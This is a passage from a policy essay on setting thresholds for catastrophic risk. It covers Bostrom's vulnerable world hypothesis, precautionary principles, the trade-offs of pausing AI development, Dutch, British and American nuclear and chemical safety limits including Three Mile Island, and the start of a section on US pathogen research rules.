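| 1 | Mass destruction becomes so easy that a few malicious people cause it | Atomic bombs made from glass, metal and a battery | Policing that stops nearly every attempt |
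| 2a | Powerful actors have strong incentives to use a very destructive technology | Nuclear arsenals that make it safe to strike first | Strong global governance |
| 2b | Very many people gain from an act that does slight damage, and the damage adds up | A climate several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide | Strong global governance and ordinary enforcement |
| 0 | A technology carries a hidden risk, and well-meaning people go ahead with it | A physics experiment that unexpectedly destroys the planet | More caution before the first use |

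Bostrom includes AI among his examples of Type 2a. In a race to build superintelligence, a leading developer might have to choose between launching a system before it is safe and giving up the lead to a less careful rival.

In Type 1 cases, Bostrom holds that a more destructive technology can make the world vulnerable even if it is harder to use. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear device, the world might not quite be vulnerable, because most cities would probably survive. It would be vulnerable if the same five people could make a pathogen that kills billions, because one success would be enough. He thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the part of the apocalyptic residual that no punishment would deter, which would be over 8,000 people in a population of eight billion.

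### Fifteen per cent of humanity

Bostrom defines "civilizational devastation" as any destructive event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or as a fall of more than 50% in global GDP that lasts more than a decade. Today, 15% of the world's population of about eight billion is 1.2 billion people, roughly three and a half times the population of the United States. It is also more than double the share of humanity killed by the First World War, the Spanish flu and the Second World War combined. The Great Depression fell well short of the economic threshold, since world GDP dropped by an estimated 15% or less and mostly recovered within a few years.

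Bostrom set the bar below human extinction because he wanted to know whether the consequences of leaving the world semi-anarchic would be bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to changing it. He writes that even people who deeply distrust government surveillance would presumably accept much more of it if it were necessary to prevent the occasional destruction of a whole region. People who value national sovereignty might likewise prefer a world government to a nuclear holocaust.

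These are good reasons for choosing a level below extinction, but they do not explain why it should be 15%. Destroying a region of 300 million people would kill less than 4% of humanity, and Bostrom's example suggests that this could justify a great deal of surveillance. The 15% figure makes more sense as a level that hardly anyone would dispute than as the lowest sufficient level. It also defines only severity, since the hypothesis does not specify a probability for "extremely likely" or a date for "at some point".

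The word "event" is also a problem. In the glass-and-battery scenario, hundreds of people acting separately each destroy a city. No single explosion kills close to 1.2 billion people, so the deaths have to be added together, and the definition doesn't specify a period for counting them.

Bostrom had earlier chosen not to set an exact threshold for a global catastrophe. In the introduction to *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), he and the astronomer Milan Ćirković wrote that a disaster causing 10,000 deaths or $10 billion in damage would not qualify, while one causing 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage would. Owen Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, in a 2016 report with the same title, set the threshold at the death of about a tenth of the world's population, or a comparable impact. Clark Chapman and David Morrison, who wrote about asteroid impacts in *Nature* in 1994, set it at the death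 of more than a quarter.

| Definition | Share of the population | Deaths among 8 billion people |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom and Ćirković (2008), clear case | About 0.1% | 10 million |
| Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2016) | About 10% | 800 million |
| Bostrom (2019) | 15% | 1.2 billion |
| Chapman and Morrison (1994) | More than 25% | More than 2 billion |

The highest figure is 200 times the lowest, and the COVID-19 pandemic falls between them. The World Health Organization estimated that the pandemic caused about 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. That is clearly a global catastrophe by the 2008 definition, but it is about an eightieth of the toll that Bostrom required in 2019. His figure is 24 million times the threshold of about 50 deaths in some American AI laws.

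The numbers differ partly because they served different purposes. Bostrom and Ćirković were marking out a subject for study, so including too much did little harm. Chapman and Morrison wanted to separate asteroids that would threaten the whole world from those that would devastate one area. Nobody on the list was proposing a point at which the state may ban a product, so a legislator who uses one of these numbers still has to explain why it suits a ban.

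### Surveillance and global governance

Bostrom rejects a general halt to drawing balls from the urn, because it would mean ending invention almost everywhere, and he thinks permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe. He does favour giving up particular lines of research, such as laser isotope separation, which could make it easier to enrich uranium for bombs while lowering the price of nuclear energy only slightly. He also wants dangerous technologies to arrive later and protective ones sooner. This requires some warning of which technologies are dangerous, so he adds to the metaphor by giving the balls different textures that hint at their colours. Any ban on a specific product depends on such hints.

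Where there are none, Bostrom sees two general safeguards. One is policing good enough to stop almost every attempt at mass destruction. In an extreme version he describes, everyone would wear a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that send encrypted recordings to a computer network. AI programs would flag suspicious behaviour to human officers, who could question the wearer or send the police or a drone. If it cost about $140 per person a year, the system could cover the whole world for less than 1% of world GDP.

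Bostrom also mentions locking people up in advance when unreliable signs suggest a greater than 1% chance that they will try to destroy a city. He predicts that after the loss of a few great cities, the public would probably support imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. The two ways of applying a threshold to uncertain dangers lead to opposite conclusions about this policy. If the city has a million inhabitants, a 1% chance of its destruction amounts to 10,000 expected deaths, well above a threshold of 1,000. But someone imprisoned on a 1% chance is 99% likely to be innocent, so a rule that requires high confidence in a person's guilt would forbid the policy.

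The other safeguard is an authority able to make states cooperate. It could order all nuclear weapons dismantled and send inspectors to verify this. It might also have to compel every state to monitor its citizens, even where the constitution protects privacy, because one unmonitored laboratory could start a pandemic that kills billions. Bostrom notes that, for the purposes of his hypothesis, a single superpower strong enough to impose its will in an emergency would also suffice.

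He does not recommend any of this. In his paper he does not judge whether the benefits of such measures outweigh their downsides, and he admits to saying almost nothing about what those downsides might be. A critic who attacked the surveillance proposal in *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* conceded, when a commenter objected, that Bostrom argues for it only "pro-tanto", meaning that he offers a reason in its favour that other reasons may outweigh. The measures he suggests starting with are much closer to ordinary regulation. They include background checks for staff in some laboratories, and having DNA synthesised by a few closely monitored companies instead of by machines that anyone can buy.

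### When a worst case justifies coercion

Even a terrible catastrophe may be too unlikely, or too hard to prevent, to justify a ban. Some versions of the precautionary principle barely consider this. *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* (2017) quotes one under which a "scientifically plausible mechanism" for catastrophe is enough reason to phase out an activity or significantly restrict it. Such a rule applies regardless of how probable the disaster is or what downsides the restriction would have.

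The philosopher Stephen Gardiner set stricter conditions in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006). He starts from maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Maximin is far too cautious for everyday life, since it would keep most people from ever crossing a road. Following John Rawls, Gardiner thinks it is reasonable when decision-makers have no reliable probabilities, care relatively little about gains beyond the minimum that the cautious option guarantees, and would risk an unacceptable outcome by choosing anything else. He adds that the outcomes must be realistic.

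Suppose a company wants to publish the weights of a model that might help someone make a pandemic virus. Nobody can reliably estimate the odds, and the worst outcome of publication is plainly unacceptable. But if the model might also help scientists cure several diseases, most people would care a great deal about those gains, so Gardiner's conditions don't support a permanent ban. They give more support to a three-month delay for testing, which would sacrifice far less. Maximin could therefore justify a weak restriction on a technology without settling whether a strong one is justified, even though the feared catastrophe is the same.

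The demand for realism is harder to apply than it looks. Hopster notes that other philosophers make similar demands. Henry Shue has an "anti-paranoia requirement", and Carter and Peterson exclude risks too small to warrant legal attention. But someone with no idea of the probabilities could not tell a realistic catastrophe from a fanciful one. Gardiner seems to need people who know enough to dismiss the fanciful cases but too little to assign useful probabilities to the rest. Many people may well be in that position, but supporters and opponents of a ban will disagree about whether the danger is realistic, and maximin cannot settle that dispute.

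The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* uses the term "decision-theoretic ignorance" for cases in which people do not even know all the possible outcomes. A black ball in Bostrom's urn that nobody has imagined is such a case. Maximin can compare only known outcomes, and the worst one may not be among them.

Cass Sunstein's version does not depend on maximin alone. *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2006) gives three reasons for taking precautions against the worst case: people sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of truly catastrophic losses; politicians put off precautions whose burdens are immediate and whose benefits come much later; and uncertainty, where probabilities are unknown, differs from risk, where they are known. The first two reasons concern familiar mistakes, so they support a ban only where a careful comparison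 of expected harms already favours it. Only the appeal to uncertainty could justify a ban that this comparison does not favour.

*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) defends extra caution on the grounds that people may reasonably give more weight to worse outcomes, even when they know the exact odds. This would justify treating a 1% chance of 4,000 deaths as worse than 40 certain deaths. Other outcomes still carry some weight, so a technology's benefits still count.

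*There is no core to precaution* replies to Gardiner that the varied precautions navigators take fit people's intuitions better than his principle does, and that no single decision rule captures them all. That seems right about navigation, where sailors can keep adjusting their course. But a law that authorises bans has to specify in advance when officials may act, so legislators must choose some rule.

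### Restrictions that could cause a catastrophe

Maximin favours restriction only if the worst result of restricting is better than the worst result of doing nothing. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, argued more broadly that strong versions of the principle give no guidance, because regulation and inaction both create risks, so a rule against creating risks forbids every option.

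Critics of severe AI controls most often raise the risk of permanent tyranny. The blogger thedavidsj reports having played a leading role in advising the American government on export controls for AI chips. In *Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe*, thedavidsj argues that whoever controlled the world's supply of computing power would hold enormous power and might use it to stay in charge for ever. The result could be worse than no future at all, because it could contain vast suffering. The post also argues that supporters of controls are wrong to compare AI chips to uranium, as they often do, because a government can monitor uranium without watching the people who use the electricity it generates. AI chips have countless legitimate uses, and no known technique can single out the dangerous ones while preserving nearly everyone else's privacy.

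Whether strict controls are justified depends on the estimates. Suppose, using invented figures, that they would cut the chance of an AI catastrophe from 10% to 2% but create a 5% chance of permanent tyranny. The controls would be worth having if the two outcomes were equally bad, because they remove eight percentage points of risk and add five, but not if tyranny were twice as bad. thedavidsj believes that the added risk is probably larger but offers no figures. The essay is more persuasive in arguing that supporters of controls should count this risk than in showing how large it is. thedavidsj also accepts some export controls and rules that make sellers identify their customers, so the objection is to severe control rather than to coercion in general.

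Bostrom recognises that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, and that if a vicious ideology captured a world government, there might be no rival state left to show that a better way exists. He quotes Julian Sanchez's warning about compulsory cameras in every home that the police may activate only with a warrant. The authorities might respect the rules for years, but the cameras would still be there when worse people took over.

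Bostrom replies that a dangerous discovery could spread within days, whereas a surveillance system would take many years to build, so the world might have to build it in advance and leave most of it switched off. He suggests dividing control among several independent parties, all of whom would have to agree before the system could operate. He also argues that a careful project begun in calm times might reduce the risk of tyranny, because it could prevent a frightened government from starting a worse project in a crisis. Even if the risk of tyranny rose overall, he thinks the protection against devastation might justify it.

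The argument that a careful project could forestall a worse one works only if a crisis would otherwise produce the worse project and the careful one stayed careful. Bostrom leaves open how likely the safeguards are to work in practice. *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* argues that even the best case, surveillance that is both worldwide and democratic, looks very hard to achieve. Undemocratic surveillance raises the risk of totalitarianism, and surveillance protects less if it is not worldwide. The economist Robin Hanson, in *Vulnerable world hypothesis* (2018), doubts that technology is making the world steadily more vulnerable in the way Bostrom fears, and warns against relying too heavily on governance.

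### The price of delaying AI

Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, has recently examined the same trade-off for AI alone. He supports efforts to restrain AI development when safety requires it. He argues that opponents who accept that unrestrained development could kill everyone are in effect planning to die in the scenarios where only restraint would save us. But he also thinks that supporters of restraint should weigh its downsides, starting with delay.

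He takes this point partly from Bostrom, who argued in 2026 that people alive today would benefit from only a fairly short pause, perhaps a few years. If safe superintelligence could greatly extend human life, some people will die in each year of waiting who would otherwise have lived to benefit from it. Let *r* be the present chance that superintelligence kills everyone, *x* the amount by which a year of safety research would lower that chance, and *d* a person's yearly chance of dying from something else. In the simplest version of the model, safe superintelligence removes *d* entirely, and waiting another year improves the person's prospects when

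(1 − *d*)(1 − *r* + *x*) > 1 − *r*

Carlsmith estimates *d*, the yearly chance of dying, at 0.75%, based on about 60 million deaths a year among eight billion people. If the risk *r* is 20%, research must lower it by about 0.6 percentage points a year to justify a delay. With Bostrom's higher estimate of 2.5% for *d*, the required reduction is about 2.1 points. For civilization as a whole, Carlsmith replaces *d* with a 0.1% yearly chance of some other existential catastrophe, so the required reduction is less than a tenth of a point. He thinks research could easily achieve this for at least a few years. He also objects to ignoring future generations, whose interests favour a longer delay.

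On this reasoning, a pause should end when another year would no longer add enough safety, even if some danger remains. Carlsmith therefore criticises people who would pause over a risk of 1% or less without asking how fast it is falling, or who would wait for something like a formal proof of safety. A fixed harm threshold cannot determine when to end a pause, because the possible catastrophe may be just as large in the fifth year as in the first, even though the benefit of one more year has shrunk.

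All this assumes that a pause works perfectly, but people who evade it can keep improving their methods. Carlsmith cites a 2024 estimate that the computation needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a group with a tenth of the leader's computing power would catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth would need about four and a half. Regulators can find large data centres fairly easily, but to be confident that nobody was doing secret research, they would need surveillance that Carlsmith considers much more frightening than controls on computing power. He thinks an international pause could hold for a few years but seriously doubts it could last for decades.

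Bostrom worries most that enforcing a worldwide pause would concentrate power, for example in one joint AI project or in a country with overwhelming military force. Democracies might also lose ground to authoritarian rivals that kept developing AI. He is less worried about regulation within one country. The American aviation regulator certifies aircraft without building any, and an AI regulator could likewise approve or stop a model without controlling one. A government can forbid one company to release one model without watching its whole population, so the fear of permanent tyranny is a much weaker objection to such an order than to worldwide controls. A threshold of 1.2 billion deaths is also far too high for such an order, because Bostrom chose that figure to weigh against much harsher measures.

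## Nuclear accident limits and Three Mile Island

Chemical and nuclear regulators plan for much smaller disasters than those Bostrom describes, and they set a tolerable frequency for each one. A Dutch planner, for example, could calculate how often an accident that killed 50 people at a chemical plant would be tolerable. Limits like this are probably the closest existing regulation comes to a numerical threshold for catastrophe, although they have rarely been the only factor in deciding whether a plant may operate.

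### A limit that falls as deaths rise

Engineers compare a plant with such a limit by drawing a frequency-severity curve, called an FN curve. An analyst lists the accidents that could happen at the plant and estimates a yearly frequency and a death toll for each. For each number *N*, the curve shows the total yearly frequency of accidents that would kill *N* or more people. The regulator draws a limit line on the same graph, and the plant fails if its curve rises above the line anywhere. According to *Safety Standards*, a textbook from the Dutch university TU Delft, the definition of a limit line includes a base point, which is the tolerated frequency of accidents that kill at least one person, and a slope, which determines how fast the tolerated frequency falls as *N* grows.

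The traditional Dutch criterion for hazardous plants has a base point of one in 1,000 per year and a slope of 2. The highest tolerated yearly frequency of accidents that kill *N* or more people is

*F*(*N*) = 10⁻³ / *N*²

An accident that kills at least 10 people is therefore allowed at most once in 100,000 years, and one that kills at least 100 at most once in 10 million years. An accident with ten times as many deaths must be a hundred times rarer. With a slope of 1 it would have to be only ten times rarer, which is roughly what multiplying harm by probability implies. The steeper slope gives extra weight to large losses, and anyone can check that weight because it is in the formula.

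Suppose a plant could have a gas leak that kills 10 people, once in 200,000 years, or an explosion that kills 50, once in a million years. Each would kill an average of one person every 20,000 years. Together, they would happen about six times in a million years, which is within the Dutch limit for 10 deaths. But the explosion alone is two and a half times as frequent as the limit for 50 deaths allows, so the plant fails.

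The Dutch separately limit each neighbour's risk of death to one in a million per year. TU Delft calculates that constant exposure to that risk would shorten an average life by about one day. Thousands of people could each face a risk this small and still all die in the same accident, so planners also want a limit on total deaths.

Dutch policy has not been equally averse to all kinds of large accidents. The thesis *How safe is safe enough?* points out that cost-benefit analyses for the country's flood defences weight every death equally, however many people die at once, even though a flood could kill far more people than an accident at a chemical plant.

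### Fifty deaths in two countries

Britain's industrial safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), sets one limit, whereas the Dutch limit varies with the number of deaths. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) classes the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above one in 5,000 per year. At 50 deaths, the Dutch formula gives 10⁻³ / 2,500, or once in 2.5 million years, so the British limit is 500 times as lenient.

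The table extends the British point along a line with a slope of 1. HSE's own figure is the one for 50 deaths.

| Deaths in one accident | Dutch limit | British limit, extended | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | Once in 100,000 years | Once in 1,000 years | 100 |
| 50 or more | Once in 2.5 million years | Once in 5,000 years | 500 |
| 1,000 or more | Once in a billion years | Once in 100,000 years | 10,000 |

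On these lines the ratio is always 10 × *N*. The factor of 10 comes from the base points, and the factor of *N* comes from the slopes. At 50 deaths, most of the disagreement is therefore about how much worse one large accident is than many small ones. This is a moral question, so better engineering data would not settle it.

The British and Dutch figures were also used differently. *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, by Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues, describes the usual British scheme, which has an unacceptable region at the top, a broadly acceptable region at the bottom and a tolerable region between them. In the tolerable region, the operator must keep reducing the risk until any further step would cost grossly more than it was worth. The figure of one in 5,000 marks the top of that region, so a British plant that meets it may still have to reduce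 its risk much further. HSE based the figure on the risk that society had been willing to tolerate around Canvey Island, a cluster of oil and gas installations on the Thames. The Dutch figure was a planning target, and local authorities could allow a plant to exceed it if they justified the decision. These differences make the practical gap smaller than a factor of 500, but estimating how much smaller would require comparing actual decisions.

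HSE has been reluctant to compel operators to reduce risk because of these totals. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which covers sites with large stocks of dangerous chemicals, describes a policy of not enforcing risk reduction where the risk is purely societal, meaning that many people could die at once but no individual's risk is high. Under this policy, operators should make the cheaper improvements voluntarily. Legal guidance quoted in HSE's *COMAH Safety Reports* does let officials consider the danger of "large numbers of people being killed in one go" when they judge whether a precaution costs too much. The potential death toll can therefore strengthen a case for compulsion, but under that policy it is not enough by itself.

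HSE recalls that some experts opposed publishing such figures because they thought the calculations too uncertain and too hard for most people to grasp, and that others expected public discussion to provoke objections to things that did not really bother anyone. HSE published an account of nuclear risk after Sir Frank Layfield recommended it in a report. Publishing it seems right, because a limit on how many people an accident may kill is partly a judgement about what the public will accept, and officials cannot make that judgement well in private.

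### The American safety goals

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took longer to choose its numbers. In 1976 its advisory committee of reactor experts suggested that a serious accident should happen less than once in a million years at each reactor, and defined "serious" as about as bad as the crash of a mid-sized jet airliner. *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, an NRC history published in August 2025, describes the committee's fuller proposal of 1980, which gave modest extra weight to accidents that kill many people quickly, using a coefficient of 1.2. If that is an exponent, as such coefficients usually are, one accident that killed 1,000 people would count as about 4,000 deaths.

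The policy the NRC adopted in 1986 has no such weighting. Its two qualitative goals are that nuclear plants should add no significant risk to any individual's life and health, and that their risks to society should be comparable to or lower than those of other ways of generating electricity. Two numerical objectives support these goals. For an average person within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of dying in all other accidents. For people within 10 miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1% of the cancer risk from all other causes. Guidance the NRC has endorsed for new reactors translates these objectives into yearly risks of 5 in 10 million for prompt death and 2 in a million for fatal cancer.

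Both objectives limit the risk to an average person and don't account for how many people live nearby. Suppose 100,000 people live within 10 miles of one plant and a million live within 10 miles of another. If each plant poses an average cancer death risk of 2 in a million a year, both meet the cancer objective, but the first would cause an expected 0.2 deaths a year and the second 2. A Dutch planner would treat the second plant as more dangerous. The NRC also wrote that a risk above 0.1% would not necessarily be significant, so a plant that exceeds the figure has not necessarily broken either of the qualitative goals.

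The best-known American figure is that a reactor core should be damaged less than once in 10,000 years of operation. The NRC included a core-melt figure in its trial policy of 1983, dropped it from the final policy in 1986 and endorsed it as a useful benchmark in 1990. In a fleet of 100 reactors that only just met it, one core would be severely damaged about every century. Core damage need not kill anyone, because a containment building surrounds the reactor, so the figure limits something that usually has to happen before a catastrophe.

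The NRC had more trouble defining a catastrophe. Its 1986 policy proposed that a "large release" of radioactive material should happen less than once in a million reactor-years, but did not define the term. Staff first suggested defining it as a release that could kill someone outside the plant. After several years of analysis, they found that any definition, combined with that frequency, would be far stricter than the health objectives it was supposed to stand in for. In 1993 the Commission allowed them to stop working on a definition.

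None of these numbers is a licensing requirement. In 1990 the Commission judged the calculations still too uncertain for that, and told staff to use the goals to assess whole regulations, not to make decisions about individual plants.

The 1986 goals have not changed, but the regulations around them are changing fast. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to overhaul its rules within 18 months. By March 2026 the agency had planned 21 proposed rules and six further final ones, according to Nuclear News' *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline* (2026). Perkins Coie's *NRC Finalizes a New Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Advanced Reactors* (2026) reports that the NRC announced one of the most important rules, Part 53, on March 25. K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) explains that this optional route to a licence makes risk calculations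 central but lets each applicant propose its own measures of overall risk and its own targets.

One commenter asked for fixed numbers, and another wanted the rule to include the 1986 health objectives, arguing that they put human health above efficiency. The NRC (2026) replied that applicants may use those objectives or propose others. Its argument for flexibility was reasonable, since "core damage" may mean little in a molten salt reactor, where the fuel can already be liquid. The drawback is that a company now proposes the standard for judging its own design, though the NRC must still approve that standard.

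In July 2026 the NRC proposed a broader overhaul of reactor licensing, which its chairman, Ho Nieh, said would remove "unnecessary conservatism". The Washington Examiner's *Nuclear regulators remove requirement* reported that the NRC also proposed to drop the long-standing requirement to keep radiation "as low as is reasonably achievable", but would retain the legal standard of "adequate protection".

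### An accident that was not extraordinary

The United States also has a written trigger based on the harm an accident causes, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had to apply it after the country's worst accident at a commercial reactor. On March 28, 1979, at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the pumps supplying water to Unit 2's steam generators stopped working. A relief valve opened and stuck open, letting cooling water escape. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling. About half of the core melted, but the containment building kept in nearly all of the radioactive material. The governor advised some people within five miles to leave. The accident was a near-catastrophe in that it might have become far worse.

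The Price-Anderson Act, which governs compensation for nuclear accidents, has special rules for an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence". If the Nuclear Regulatory Commission declares one, it becomes easier to win compensation, but the declaration does not affect whether reactors can keep running. People who sue no longer have to prove that the plant's owner was negligent, as they otherwise might. The owner also cannot argue that they contributed to their own injuries, and they have longer to sue. They must still prove that they suffered a loss, how large it was and that the accident caused it.

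An accident has to pass two tests. The first requires a substantial release of radioactive material or radiation beyond the site. Under NRC regulations, a release is substantial if it gives someone offsite a dose of more than 20 rem to the whole body, 30 rem to the thyroid or 60 rem to the skin, or if it contaminates land to specified levels. (Americans receive about 0.3 rem a year from natural sources.) The second requires substantial damage offsite. Five deaths or hospital admissions from radiation within 30 days would be enough, as would $5 million in total losses.

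The NRC (1980) found that the Three Mile Island accident did not meet the first test. The highest dose anyone received was probably about 0.075 rem, less than 1/200 of the whole-body level. The regulations also count doses that people "could have" received, so NRC staff calculated the dose for a hypothetical person who constantly moved to wherever the radiation was strongest. Based on actual measurements and a generous allowance for error, this person's whole-body dose would still have been one-fourteenth of the level required. The skin dose would have been closer, within a factor of 1.6 of its level.

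Lawyers for local residents proposed a different hypothetical person, a child who stayed at the edge of the site and downwind for all 43 days on which the plant released radioactive iodine. They argued that the child's thyroid dose would have met the threshold. The Commission rejected this as unrealistic. It was willing to treat the thresholds as a guide and said it would have accepted a reasonable estimate in the tens of rem, but it thought relying on an impossible case would defeat the purpose of objective criteria.

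The Commission was probably right about the child. The more important limitation is that the law lets officials imagine a person standing in a more dangerous place, but not a reactor behaving differently. They could not consider what would have happened if the containment had failed or the operators had taken longer to restore cooling. That omission makes sense in a compensation law, because people do not need damages for a release that never occurred, but it would make the same test useless as a trigger for measures to prevent the next accident.

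The Commission made no finding on damage. Residents claimed for mental suffering, lost business and lower property values, and officials could not easily add up these losses without a trial. The Commission acknowledged that an accident that forced a widespread evacuation, with heavy losses, but released very little radiation would not qualify either. In 1981 insurers settled a class action over Three Mile Island for $25 million. That is five times the total losses that the regulations require, though a settlement does not prove the losses.

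The Commission agreed that its criteria needed review, and one commissioner, Victor Gilinsky, thought they reflected an outdated and overly relaxed view of radiation. Two campaign groups had already petitioned the NRC in July 1979. According to the NRC's later summary, they wanted it to declare the accident extraordinary and bring the criteria closer to what Congress had intended. In 2000, staff asked the NRC to reject the petition and withdraw the amendments it had proposed in the meantime. In *21 Years Later, Government Denies Three Mile Island Accident Was Extraordinary* (2000), Public Citizen complained about both the answer and the delay.

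### Shutdown orders and adequate protection

The NRC acted much faster against reactors that had not had an accident. Babcock & Wilcox, which designed the damaged reactor, had supplied seven operating reactors at other plants. NRC staff concluded that the design was unusually sensitive to a loss of feedwater, the fault that had started the accident. In May 1979, less than two months after the accident, the agency ordered that these reactors not run until their owners had improved equipment and procedures and trained the operators. The owners had already agreed to shut the reactors down, and the orders made those agreements binding.

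Most of the seven reactors were running again that summer. In a separate proceeding, the NRC ordered the undamaged Unit 1 at Three Mile Island to stay closed, and it did not restart until October 1985. The orders were based on a fault the agency had identified and a list of repairs, not on a number of deaths or an estimated frequency of accidents. For most of the owners, the list also set out what they had to do to restart their reactors.

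These powers come from the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which requires "adequate protection" of public health and safety but leaves the agency to decide what that means. The NRC presumes that a plant which complies with its regulations is adequately safe, but it can demand more if new information reveals an unforeseen hazard or shows that a known one is much more likely than previously thought. In 1990 the Commission called adequate protection a case-by-case finding and saw no need for a general definition. In 2026 it again declined to define the term, writing that no single requirement determines whether a plant is "safe enough".

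The phrase "adequate protection" matters because the NRC may consider cost only when it asks for more than that. To require an extra improvement at an existing plant, it must normally show a "substantial increase" in safety that justifies the expense. The Commission has explained that "substantial" means important or significant to a large degree, which gives little guidance. In some cases its staff apply a clearer test, counting a change as substantial if it reduces the yearly frequency of core damage by at least one in 10,000. The numbers therefore matter most for improvements that the agency considers desirable but not essential, while the owner has to rely on the agency's judgement for the essential ones.

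That judgement was poor before March 1979. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, a Babcock & Wilcox plant in Ohio, and the operators cut back the emergency cooling there too. The reactor was at low power and was not damaged. *Three Mile Island* (1980), by Congress's auditors at the GAO, reviewed eight investigations of the 1979 accident and reported that the NRC had known about many of the deficiencies behind it for some time but had not considered most of them important. The NRC could legally have acted on the 1977 near miss but did not do so until a core had melted. A rule requiring an investigation whenever operators wrongly turned off emergency cooling might have helped more than any limit on deaths.

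### Failure records and fault trees

In 1967 F. R. Farmer of the United Kingdom Atomic Energy Authority suggested limiting how often reactors could have accidents, with stricter limits for accidents that would release more radioactive iodine. But nobody had a method for calculating the risk of a whole reactor until 1975, when the NRC published its *Reactor Safety Study*. The study relied heavily on fault trees, which start from a failure, such as no water reaching the steam generators, and work backwards through every combination of broken pumps, closed valves and lost power that could cause it. Although reactors almost never melt down, pumps and valves fail often enough for engineers to count the failures and estimate the probabilities.

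Suppose a reactor's main feedwater supply fails once a year, and each of its two backup lines fails one time in 100. If the backups fail independently, both will fail one time in 10,000, and the reactor will lose all its feedwater once in 10,000 years. Now suppose a maintenance mistake also leaves both lines closed one time in 1,000. The reactor will then lose all its feedwater about 11 times as often, although every pump is as reliable as before. Something similar happened at Three Mile Island, where workers had left valves closed on both backup lines and the operators took eight minutes to notice.

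Analysts can add shared causes like this to a fault tree, but only if they think of them. The advisory committee warned the NRC in 1987 that risk analysis suffers from "a fundamental inability to accurately predict and calculate precise values of risk". Risk analysis also had no good way to account for how well a company runs its plant. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American group that has long criticised the nuclear industry, gives the example of Sequoyah and Watts Bar, two Tennessee plants with the same design and the same owner. An accident at Watts Bar was first estimated to be about 13 times as likely as one at Sequoyah, then only twice as likely after a recalculation. A threshold of one in 10,000 is hard to apply if the estimate can change that much without a comparable change in the plant.

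The core-damage figure can be checked roughly against the operating record. The world's power reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years, and five cores have melted, one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. That is one meltdown for every 4,000 reactor-years, or two and a half times the rate set by the American benchmark. However, only Three Mile Island was under the NRC's rules, and a single tsunami caused all three meltdowns at Fukushima. The benchmark therefore looks optimistic but not absurd. This record is much too short to test a limit of one large release in a million reactor-years.

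The Fukushima accident contaminated land and drove large numbers of people from their homes, but the numerical objectives in the American goals count only deaths. NRC staff had pointed out this omission in 1997, after Chernobyl, and they raised it again in 2012. The Commission then chose to update its cost-benefit guidance without adding a goal for land or property.

The NRC left sabotage out of its 1983 safety goals because it had no basis for measuring the risk. Engineers cannot use equipment failure records to estimate how many people will try to wreck a reactor, or whether they will aim for a combination of failures that the designers thought too unlikely to matter. The risk of deliberate misuse of an AI model is also hard to measure, because attackers choose their methods and change them when a defence works.

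## American rules on dangerous pathogen research

In some biological research, the hazard does not exist until an experiment creates it. Since 2014 the American government has refused to fund certain experiments because of the organisms they might produce. None of its rules mentions a number of deaths. They apply when scientists or officials expect an experiment to give a pathogen certain properties, such as the ability to spread more easily.

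### The ferret experiments and the 2014 pause

The U.S. Government (2014) explained in a list of frequently asked questions that "gain of function" covers "any modification" that gives a biological agent new or enhanced activity, which includes a lot of routine biology. The controversy concerns a small part of this work, experiments that might make a dangerous pathogen deadlier or more contagious in people.

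The debate began in 2011 with H5N1 bird flu, which had killed about 60% of the people known to have caught it but rarely passed from one person to another. Two laboratories, one run by the virologist Ron Fouchier at Erasmus MC in Rotterdam, produced versions that spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers often use as stand-ins for humans. *COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates* explains that the laboratories were looking for genetic markers that health authorities could watch for in wild viruses. The American government's biosecurity advisers asked for a halt to publication while they considered whether the details would help someone make a weapon.

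In January 2012, Fouchier and 38 other scientists agreed to pause such experiments for 60 days, though nobody could have penalised them for resuming early. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* recounts that they extended the pause and ended it a year after announcing it.

In October 2014, the U.S. government stopped new funding for projects "reasonably anticipated" to make influenza viruses, or the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS, more harmful or more transmissible in mammals by the respiratory route. It also asked scientists who already had funding for such work to pause it voluntarily. About 18 projects at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, might have fit the description.

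Mice are mammals, so the pause's wording could cover an experiment that made a coronavirus more harmful to mice, even if the strain became no more dangerous to people. Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, supported the pause but thought such coronavirus studies might or might not belong to the research that worried them.

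### Expected deaths from one laboratory

Lipsitch and Inglesby wanted the pause to continue until independent experts had measured the risk. To show that this was possible, they estimated the expected deaths from one year of work on a deadly, transmissible flu virus in one laboratory. They multiplied the chance that a worker catches the virus by the chance that it then spreads around the world and by the number of people it would kill.

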